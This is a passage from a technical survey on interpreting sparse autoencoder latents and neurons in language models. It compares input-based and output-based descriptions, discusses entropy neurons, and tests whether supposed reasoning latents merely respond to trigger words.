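Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They required an SAE latent that promotes a specific later word. Subtracting the latent's direction had to remove that word from the output and change the next token and at least one other token before the word. When they gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No latent passed the test. The latents that promoted "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote it, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised. This test can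 miss a plan if the SAE has no latent for the word.

They then tested 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing latents for "1" when the model was about to write a comma made it close the bracket instead, so it never wrote the instruction to sort by that element.

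The earliest of these latents is in layer 0, at the word "sorted". The model has had only one layer of attention to gather information about the task, so the latent is unlikely to reflect a plan based on the whole problem. It may respond to "sorted" itself and promote "1" because the two often occur close together in code. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that, for some latents that pass their test, only one of the ten tokens they promote most seems relevant to the task. If the latent at "sorted" is one of these, a token table might predict its firing perfectly.

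## Units defined by their effect on the output

One set of weights determines when an SAE latent fires, and another determines the direction it adds to the residual stream. Even an accurate token table for the latent at "sorted" would therefore not show that it promotes "1".

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a latent that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, it promoted words about war. A reader would label it "business competition" from the texts alone and "war" from the output alone. Together, the two labels suggest that the latent helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

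The blog version of the study, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on words like "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year", as in "election year".

### Three ways to describe a unit

Researchers usually describe a unit by asking a second language model what the unit's top-activating texts have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this method with two that start from the output.

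The first is vocabulary projection:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

In this formula, v is the unit's direction and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its last step. The unembedding matrix W_U turns a residual-stream vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes the token more likely to come next, so the unit directly promotes tokens with large positive entries in w and suppresses those with large negative entries. The explainer model receives the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest entries. Computing w takes a single matrix multiplication and requires no text, but it ignores what later layers do with the direction, so the method is less reliable for units in early layers.

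The second method, token change, includes those later layers. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the unit set to a high value. They averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions and gave the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest averages and the 20 with the lowest.

### Testing descriptions at both ends

For the input test, a language model used a description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the unit's average peak activation was higher on the first five. This test is much more lenient than an F1 score. For example, "Fires on stop" would probably pass for the latent that fires only after "don't" or "can't".

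For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the unit at four strengths while it continued each of three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two random units. A judge model then tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the unit's description, so guessing would succeed 33 percent of the time.

The samples included 4,160 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For two of these groups, the table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with margins of error of about 2 points.

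| Source of the description | Gemma latents, input | Gemma latents, output | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating text | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

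Descriptions based on text did better on the input test, and those based on the output did better on the output test. For the Gemma latents, which come from the residual stream, combining all three sources improved both scores by about 10 points over the best single method. Output scores for the neurons were low with every method, and those of the text-based descriptions were barely above chance.

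Output methods don't always have an advantage. For SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions from text passed the output test 71.8 percent of the time, about as often as those from token change (72.0 percent) and more often than those from vocabulary projection (64.2 percent).

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared text and projection descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma latents. The two were similar for 41 percent of the latents. For 23 percent, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as events and time. For another 23 percent, the projection description was a broader version of the text description, and for 13 percent the two had no clear connection.

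Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs they had missed. Some latents are "dead", meaning they never fire on any text in a large dataset. The researchers took 1,850 of these from Gemma 2 2B and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, built from the tokens the latent promotes or suppresses and from descriptions of those tokens. The prompts activated 62 percent of the dead latents in residual-stream SAEs and 9 percent of those in feed-forward SAEs. In 73 percent of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. A token table would have no entry for these latents only because the right token never appeared in the right place. But 1,600 prompts give a latent many chances to fire, so trying the same number of random tokens would help show how much the output descriptions contributed.

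### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two numbers. Both start from the list ℓ of the 20 tokens that rank highest in a latent's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firing tokens that are on this list:

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

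where T contains the most active token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to write a word from ℓ. After the prompt "In my experience,", they find the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without.

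They computed both scores for 100 latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern is reversed. Both scores are low in the layers between. Few latents score high on both.

A layer 8 latent that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Forcing it very high made the model write "school school school", so the latent does affect the output, but by promoting what usually follows "primary". A layer 22 latent that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a moderate strength produced "She saw a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

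An input rule can still predict a latent that has a low input score. A latent that fired only on "tourism" and promoted "Malibu" would score 0, although a token table would predict it perfectly. The decline in input scores with depth therefore shows that the words that activate a latent and the words it promotes become less alike, not that the activating words become harder to list, which is what the falling N2G scores show for neurons.

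Selecting latents by output score also improves steering. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of words from ℓ in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Part of this increase follows from the selection itself, because the output score already measures whether the latent promotes those words. AxBench is a fairer test. In this steering benchmark, a language model judges whether the text expresses a given concept, reads well and follows the instructions. The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 9B.

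| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered latents with AxBench's original numbers. The filtered scores are 1.9 times as high as those from their own unfiltered run at layer 20, and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter.

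### An agent that describes both ends

Joining an input description to an output description doesn't explain how the two are related. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that writes three hypotheses about each latent: what activates it, what it promotes, and how one leads to the other. The agent tests each hypothesis and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds.

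One of its tools, short-context probing, is close to a token table built by experiment. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the latent. The score for an input description is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often prompts that should activate the latent do, and how often closely related prompts that shouldn't activate it don't. On 100 Gemma 2 2B latents, descriptions based on a single template scored 72.7 percent at first and 88.5 percent after revision, while those that started from ordinary text examples went from 82.1 to 91.4 percent. For a single latent, probing required 87 percent less text than searching a corpus.

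Single tokens therefore reveal much about what activates these latents. But a template this short cannot activate a latent that fires only after an earlier "If" or a page of German, so the agent would have to choose a longer context. The score also counts whole prompts, so it doesn't show whether a description predicts the exact token on which a latent fires.

For 215 of 250 latents, the agent found input and output descriptions that both passed their tests. Liu and colleagues then classified how the two were related:

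| Relation | Share | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" | British forms such as "whilst" |

The distinction between the first two groups is loose. One latent in the second group fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", which another reader might well call the same concept. The tourism latent shows why the distinction still matters, since a reader would not expect a list of particular destinations from "tourism" alone.

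The agent's descriptions also helped to choose latents for steering. On 500 concepts from AxBench, this time with Gemma 2 2B, selecting latents this way gave results 23.2 percent better than no selection and 30.5 percent better than selection by output score, averaged over different degrees of strictness. Selection by output score therefore did about 6 percent worse than no selection, so its benefit in the larger model may not carry over to this smaller one.

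### Removing single-token latents

A latent that fires on one word is the easiest kind to describe with an input rule, but the model might not use that latent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3.9 million latents from six models and ablated some that seemed to stand for a single token.

Their survey found that only 364 of about 295,000 latents in GPT-2 small qualified, or 0.12 percent. The study reports 1.48 percent because it divides by the number of latents in one layer. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated over a third for the same model. The survey's strict definition explains at least part of the difference. At least 60 percent of a latent's 20 strongest firings had to be on the same word, and the strongest had to exceed the second strongest by at least 30 percent of its value. As written, this rule would exclude a latent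 that fires equally strongly on twenty occurrences of "weather".

For the ablations, they instead selected latents whose directions closely match one token's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents that token. At each position where such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution and measured the change in the token's logit. In 178 of 208 layers, counted over seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed random latents with similar activations.

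The selection alone could produce this result, because removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding should make that token less likely. Cho and colleagues therefore also compared the latents with others whose directions match an embedding equally well, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

However, the effects are small. With one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average change in the logit was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. A change of −0.26 multiplies the token's odds of coming next by about 0.77. The measure is also strange for a latent that detects the current word. If the latent fires on "weather", the test measures whether removing it makes a second "weather" less likely, though the next word is far more likely to be "patterns" or "conditions". The change in the model's loss on the actual next word would be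 a better test of whether the model needs the latent.

Early latents had little direct effect on the output, but removing one disturbed the layers after it 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing a late one. Part of this difference arises because early latents have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a latent in the first quarter has roughly eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

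The role of a latent also seems to depend on the SAE. In the two models with LlamaScope SAEs, 96 to 98 percent of the affected tokens stayed within twice their original rank at the same layer after ablation, so other latents apparently carried the same information. For most of the other SAEs, the figure was 62 to 71 percent. The study attributes the difference to SAE training, but it used LlamaScope only on Llama-type models and the other SAEs only on different models, so the difference could come from the models instead.

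### How many output tokens change

Cho and colleagues tracked one token per latent. Gao and colleagues instead measured how widely the effect of an ablation spreads. They ablated one latent at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded the change in every token's logit at 16 positions, starting with the current one. At each position, they subtracted the median change, because raising every logit equally has no effect on the probabilities. If x is the list of all these changes, the measure is

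(L1/L2)² = (Σ|xᵢ|)² / Σxᵢ²

This measure equals m if m entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, so it acts as an effective number of affected tokens. Dividing it by the length of the list gives the effective share of tokens affected.

The share was 10 to 14 percent for SAE latents. For single entries of the residual-stream vector, it was 60 percent, close to the 64 percent (2/π) expected from random changes. The effects of latents are therefore much more concentrated. But 10 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens per position, which seems like far too many for a latent that promotes one word.

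The measure is very sensitive to small background changes, though. Suppose an ablation changes one token's logit by 5 and each of the other 50,256 by 0.01 in either direction. Then L1 is about 508, the squared L2 is about 30, and the effective number is about 8,600, or 17 percent of the vocabulary. So a latent with one strong effect could score worse than the latents in the study. The measure also doesn't capture whether the affected tokens have anything in common.

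### A latent that promotes "an"

An input rule can be accurate but miss the unit's effect, as with elections and years. A unit can also have a very simple effect but no workable input rule. For example, a hypothetical latent might fire just before the model writes "an" and a noun that starts with a vowel sound.

| Text so far | Likely next words | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty minutes make | an hour | fires on "make" |
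| Sixty seconds make | a minute | nothing |
| The largest land animal is | an elephant | fires on "is" |
| The tallest land animal is | a giraffe | nothing |

A token table would store "make" and "is" and predict that the unit fires in all four cases, which is wrong for two of them. It would do far worse on ordinary text. If one "is" in a hundred comes before "an", the entry for "is" has a precision of 1 percent. A longer n-gram table could store "The largest land animal is", but that wouldn't help with "A bird that hunts at night is", where the next words are "an owl". Almost any word can come before "an", so more examples would keep adding entries without revealing a pattern.

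On the output side, "the latent promotes 'an'" is a sufficient description. Vocabulary projection would rank "an" at or near the top of the tokens the latent promotes. GPT-2 Large has a real neuron much like this one, and Arora and colleagues' neuron for forms of "be" is similar.

The output description is also a kind of token rule, a table with one number per token that stays the same in every context. Unlike an input table, which covers only the tokens in its examples, it covers every token, because W_U has a row for each one. A latent that promotes the names of capitals would therefore raise hundreds of names, including ones that are rare in text. But as with an input table, the table doesn't include the category, so someone still has to notice that the words at the top are capitals.

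A researcher could turn this description into a surrogate that predicts that the latent fires whenever the next token is "an". The surrogate would get all four sentences right and be as simple as a token table. But it uses the next token, which isn't available when the model computes the latent. To predict "an" from the earlier text, the model must infer that the answer is an elephant. The rule is short because it leaves out that inference. It describes what the latent contributes, but not how the model determines when to activate it.

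The next token in a text can differ from the model's prediction. A unit that promotes "an" may fire where the author wrote "a large elephant", and the surrogate would wrongly count the firing as an error. Using the model's own prediction avoids this problem but requires running the model. Planning latents are even harder for a next-token rule to reproduce, because the word they represent may come half a dozen tokens later.

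The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* (2026) proposes a way to sort latents by whether they are easier to describe by their input or their output, using little compute. It would take each latent's strongest firings and compare the tokens up to each one across firings, then do the same for the tokens after it. If the earlier tokens resemble each other, a simple count could label the input. If the later tokens do, as for a latent that Anthropic researchers labelled "say a capital", a count could label the output. Only the remaining latents would need a method that takes more compute. The author hasn't tested the proposal, but it would help show how many of the units that fail an input rule can be described just as simply by their output.

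### Neurons that promote no word

Some units have a clear effect on the output that no list of tokens describes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently fire on the same inputs in different models. It also used patterns in neurons' weights to identify several roles they play. Some neurons make the next token more or less likely to belong to a particular set, an effect that a token list can describe. Others switch off attention heads or change the entropy (uncertainty) of the next-token distribution.

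Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed how these entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix W_U shrinks about a dozen of the 768 directions almost to nothing, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions.

The effect comes from the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size. When an entropy neuron adds a large amount in directions that W_U does not use, the divisor grows and the components that W_U uses shrink. For example, three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

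To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the effect on loss much smaller, and in some cases removed most of it. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

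Vocabulary projection would be misleading for an entropy neuron. Every list of logits has a top 50, even if the logits barely differ, and an explainer model would probably find some theme in those tokens. Token change would pick up a real effect but probably misdescribe it. Shrinking all logits lowers the high ones and raises the low ones, so the neuron would seem to suppress common words and promote rare ones.

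That description would fit token frequency neurons, another type the same researchers discovered. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the one the model would make without context. A list of the most affected tokens would include common words but would not show that the neuron adjusts the whole vocabulary on one scale.

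Input rules may not describe entropy neurons any better. These neurons act, for example, on repeated text, where induction heads make the model more likely to predict the same continuation as before. The entropy neurons then lower the model's confidence, which limits the loss if the text departs from the earlier passage. Exact tokens can't express repetition, as with Foote and colleagues' neuron for repeated sequences. A table of tokens would then capture neither the neurons' input condition nor their effect on the output, although the short phrase "lowers confidence when the text repeats itself" describes both.

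## Supposed reasoning latents that respond to particular words

Token rules can fail on a unit that has a short description in words, such as an entropy neuron. Conversely, a few words can explain much of the activity of a unit that researchers have given an abstract label. The best-studied case is reasoning. Models that solve problems step by step write long traces full of phrases like "wait" and "let me check". Several groups have found SAE latents that are more active on such traces than on other text, and have called them reasoning features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether latents like these respond to the reasoning or to its wording.

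Four invented texts show why a latent that responds to a word is easy to confuse with one that responds to reasoning. One latent fires on the word "wait", another on backtracking (noticing a mistake and correcting it), and a third on either.

| Text | "Wait" latent | Backtracking latent | Either-cause latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, 7 times 8 is 56, so the total is wrong. | fires | fires | fires |
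| But 7 times 8 is 56, so the total is wrong. | nothing | fires | fires |
| Wait by the gate until six. | fires | nothing | fires |
| The gate opens at six. | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Comparing reasoning traces with ordinary text mostly means comparing corrections that contain "wait" with plain statements like the one about opening hours. All three latents behave the same as one another on both kinds of text, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish them.

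### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues began with exactly this kind of comparison. They took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts from the Pile, a large public text collection, each at most 64 tokens long. They ran the experiment once with traces for hard mathematics problems (the s1K-1.1 dataset) and once with traces for general questions (the General Inquiry Thinking Chain-of-Thought dataset). For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in every text and computed Cohen's d:

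d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the 100 latents with the highest d. The average d of these latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across models, layers and datasets. If activations followed a bell curve, then at a d of 0.8 a random reasoning text would activate the latent more strongly than a random ordinary text 71 percent of the time. So even the best candidates separate the two kinds of text only moderately well.

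A latent for reasoning in general should appear on both the mathematics list and the general list. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 latents had only 11 to 32 in common.

### Adding trigger words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues then identified each latent's triggers, the single tokens, pairs of tokens and runs of three tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into ordinary texts in eight ways. For example, they put three trigger tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. Some versions also kept the words that usually come before a trigger. Three tokens make up less than 5 percent of a 64-token text.

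They then compared 500 texts with triggers to 500 without, and classified each latent by its largest response. Latents with a d of at least 0.8 were "token-driven", those from 0.5 to 0.8 were "partially token-driven", and those from 0.2 to 0.5 were "weakly token-driven". Latents with a smaller or statistically insignificant response were "context-dependent". The table gives the number of latents, out of 100, in the token-driven and context-dependent classes.

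| Model and layer | Mathematics: token-driven | Mathematics: context-dependent | General: token-driven | General: context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 54 | 21 | 47 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 55 | 33 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 38 | 25 | 29 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 58 | 10 | 46 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 10 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 11 | 39 | 28 |
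| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 23 | 25 | 41 |

Over all 14 lists, 44 percent of the latents were token-driven, 12 percent were partially token-driven, 18 percent were weakly token-driven, and 26 percent were context-dependent. The paper's headline figure, that 45 to 90 percent of latents respond to injection, includes the weak class. Without it, the range is 29 to 75 percent. Weakly token-driven latents hardly count as word detectors, because at a d of 0.2, a text with triggers activates the latent more strongly than one without only 56 percent of the time.

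Trigger words mattered much less in two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At most 6 latents per list were token-driven, and 44 to 57 percent were context-dependent. Llama 3.1 8B was closer to the models in the table.

The classes compare texts with triggers to ordinary texts, so they don't show whether triggers make the latents as active as real reasoning does. For the mathematics latents in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with triggers and 558 on reasoning text. Adding a few words therefore closed 94 percent of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, and by that measure the words closed only 36 percent of the gap. A few very active latents probably dominate the averages.

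Putting the triggers at the start worked best for 70 percent of the latents in that layer, which suggests that these latents need little surrounding context. However, the comparison texts had no inserted words. Inserting three unrelated words at the start would show how much of the response comes from the triggers and how much from disturbing the text.

### How concentrated the activation is

Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a latent's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most on average. Depending on the configuration, 30 to 78 percent of the selected latents had a concentration above 0.5. The percentage was lowest for mathematics in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and highest for general questions in layer 27 of the same model.

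Concentration measures how much of a latent's activity a short list of tokens covers, so it is similar to a token table's recall but doesn't measure precision. A latent that fired only on full stops at the end of a deduction would have a concentration of 1, but a table with an entry for the full stop would predict that it fires at the end of every sentence. The injection test addresses this by checking whether the token is enough to make the latent fire in other contexts.

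The two measures don't always match. Concentration was higher for general questions than for mathematics in all seven model layers, but in five of them, more of the general latents than of the mathematics latents were context-dependent. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, only 32 percent of the mathematics latents had a concentration above 0.5, while 90 percent responded at least weakly to injection. High concentration is a reason to try a token rule, but measuring concentration can't replace trying the rule.

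### Rewriting the text

For the context-dependent latents, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. They took up to 20 latents from each list, 248 in total. For each latent, Gemini proposed a pattern that might explain it, then wrote texts that followed the pattern but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning texts on which the latent was most active, keeping the meaning but avoiding the pattern.

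A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent to more than half of the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that value. Gemini made five attempts at each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then made the final classification.

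None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. None of another 117 latents from Llama 3.1 and the Gemma 2 models qualified either.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on first-person text with words like "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". It also fired on a description of someone filtering a colony's water supply. It did not fire on a paraphrase about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives away 4, even though the paraphrase kept the subtraction. A longer token rule might capture much of this latent, so a "context-dependent" latent may still depend on particular words.

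Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. Another paraphrase for the same latent starts from a passage in which the writer considers how to answer a question about AI, and turns it into a plain statement about current trends. This removes the deliberation along with the wording. One of the texts "without reasoning" for a different latent explains how to pack china by wrapping the plates separately and then cushioning the cups. This is arguably a plan, and the paper's definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning.

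The standard is also very strict, because a few hand-picked texts can disqualify a latent that correctly classifies most ordinary texts. Ma and colleagues don't report a positive control, meaning a unit that is known to track reasoning and passes the test, so it is unclear whether any single unit could pass. They acknowledge that a latent may respond to both wording and reasoning, and that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents.

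They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked mathematics latents. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the first two latents seem to have disrupted the model's answers altogether, which reveals little about what the latents represent.

### Why an SAE might favour words

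Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up the wording and lose the reasoning. Suppose the model's vector during reasoning is

h = a v + b g

where v is one fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread evenly over many directions that vary from text to text. Suppose also that the SAE has a latent for every direction, all at right angles, and pays a penalty of λ per unit of activation. The best code then reduces the size of every component by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero.

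With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 0.9 of its value. If g covers 1,000 directions, each of its components is typically about 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1, and less than 0.2 percent of g's squared length survives. If g covers only 10 directions, 59 percent survives. The result therefore depends on the assumption that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, which the paper does not test.

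Dooms and Wilhelm's simpler explanation is that common n-grams dominate the training data. They found that SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct a token more accurately the more common it is. They also found that when they removed all but the last three tokens of a text, the model's vector at the last token stayed similar in every layer.

Cosine similarity can be high because all vectors in a layer have a large part in common, so another of their tests is more informative. They compared the vector at the end of a text with the vectors that single tokens produce without context. In each model and layer they tested, the closest match was the text's own last token, or a variant that differed only in spaces or capitals, more than 20 percent of the time, even though one of the models, Gemma 2B, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. An SAE can therefore reduce much of its error by learning to identify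 the current token.

Their remedy, the lookup table mentioned earlier, adds a learned vector L(xₜ) to the reconstruction:

x̂ = Vz + b + L(xₜ)

At the start of training, L(xₜ) is based on the vector the token produces without context. With the table, SAEs for GPT-2 small needed about 25 percent fewer active latents for the same accuracy and matched the final accuracy of ordinary SAEs in a sixth to a tenth of the training time. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, replacing the layer 12 vectors with SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 7.6 percent without the table and 4.5 percent with it.

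But removing the single-token latents mostly uncovered latents for slightly longer patterns. Dooms and Wilhelm sorted the first 25 latents of one such SAE by hand, and only one followed an overall theme (film plots). Many of the others responded to word fragments, word pairs or skip-grams. The table also isn't used to compute whether a latent fires, so the SAE could still have a latent for "wait". Nobody seems to have run the injection test on SAEs with a lookup table to see whether they have fewer token-driven reasoning latents.

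### A trigger may not be the only cause

Injection shows that a word can be enough to activate a latent, but not that the word is necessary. In the table of invented texts, both the "wait" latent and the either-cause latent fire on "Wait by the gate until six". Only a correction without the word "wait" distinguishes them. Ma and colleagues used paraphrases only on latents that had not responded to injection, so they did not test the token-driven latents this way.

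Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, partly filled this gap. They repeated the injection test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and got nearly the same class sizes, with 46, 12, 21 and 21 latents from token-driven to context-dependent, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 in the original. They then paraphrased texts that activated the latents and, separately, shuffled the tokens. A latent that responds to meaning should keep more of its activation under paraphrase than one that responds to words, and less under shuffling. The difference between the two measures shifted further towards meaning with each class, starting from the token-driven latents.

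They also measured how widely a latent's activation depends on the text. If p(t) is the share of influence that comes from the token at position t, estimated from how strongly the activation reacts to a tiny change in that token's vector, a latent's nonlocality is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

H is 0 bits if all the influence comes from one token and 7 bits if it comes equally from 128. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" had 0.98 bits, equivalent to equal influence from about two tokens, while one for expressions of uncertainty had 5.09 bits, equivalent to about 34. Among the supposed reasoning latents, a randomly chosen context-dependent latent had higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73 to 84 percent of the time.

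The absolute values are closer than this suggests. In layer 19, token-driven latents averaged 4.38 bits of nonlocality and context-dependent ones 4.68, equivalent to about 21 and 26 tokens. Even the token-driven latents seem to use a good deal of context, so a trigger word probably doesn't fully explain them. However, nonlocality measures only how widely a latent draws on context, so these values don't show whether it represents anything abstract.

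Another objection is that injected text is unnatural. The model may process a web page that opens with three reasoning words as if it were the start of a reasoning trace. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gives this some support. It found that seemingly uninformative opening tokens can raise the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B on mathematics problems, and that the most effective ones make its activations more similar to those on reasoning traces in its training data. If a trigger word helps start reasoning, a latent that tracks the resulting state should respond to it. Ma and colleagues recorded only the highest activation in each text, but checking whether the latent stays active long after the trigger would help distinguish a lasting state from a reaction to the word.

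### Other SAEs and other directions

The results may also reflect one type of SAE more than the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They chose one latent for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, and tested it on 100 passages of each kind. They also had a language model write two versions of the passages, one with the reasoning but not the usual cue words, and one with cue words but not the reasoning.

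The backtracking latent from the passage-level SAE detected 66 percent of the passages without cue words, while those from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5 percent. The thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 5 percent of ordinary documents, so the token-level latents flagged these passages no more often than unrelated text. They seem to detect backtracking only when cue words are present.

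However, the rewriting targeted the particular words that activated the token-level SAEs, which made the test harder for those SAEs. The advantage was also smaller when averaged over all five kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues scored each SAE by averaging its detection rate on passages without cues and its rejection rate on passages with only cues. A standard token-level SAE scored 46.6 percent, and three versions of an SAE trained on both a passage and its neighbour scored 59 to 64 percent. A detector that never fired would score 50 percent. A passage-level latent could still be adding up many words that are common in stories about changed plans, so it would be useful to compare it with a bag-of-words rule.

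Evidence also comes from outside SAEs. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that causes backtracking when added to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They conclude that token-level properties don't easily explain the effect. The direction doesn't cause backtracking in the original Llama model, so further training seems to have given it a new use. This result concerns the direction's effect on output, so it is compatible with the finding that many latents respond to particular words. But it is a reason not to infer from those latents that the model contains nothing more abstract.

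### Trying a token rule first

These objections limit what injection can show about the model, but they don't justify an abstract label that rests only on a comparison of reasoning with ordinary text, because a token rule explains the result equally well. A token rule is also quick to test. Ma and colleagues selected 100 latents and ran the injections in about an hour on one graphics processor. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, also treats injection and paraphrase as ways to challenge a reasoning label.

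Latents need this check even when steering with them works. Lin and colleagues examined 25 latents that other researchers had selected as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. They found that 21 of the latents fired almost only on the first token of an undisguised request, while the other four responded to content. Steering with all 25 raised the share of disguised requests that the model handled safely from 51 to 89 percent. Steering with the 21 alone raised it to 91 percent, while steering with the other four left it at 50 percent. The improvement therefore did not show that the latents recognised harmful intent. Comparing them with a rule based only on a token's position would have exposed the problem before anyone called them detectors of harm.

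Researchers should fit the token rule first because it determines which texts to test next. If a token table explains a supposed backtracking latent, the useful texts are corrections that lack the trigger words and sentences that contain those words but correct nothing. The label "backtracking" is justified only to the extent that the latent classifies these texts correctly where the table does not.

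## Rule failure without meaning: untrained networks, mixed units and dense latents

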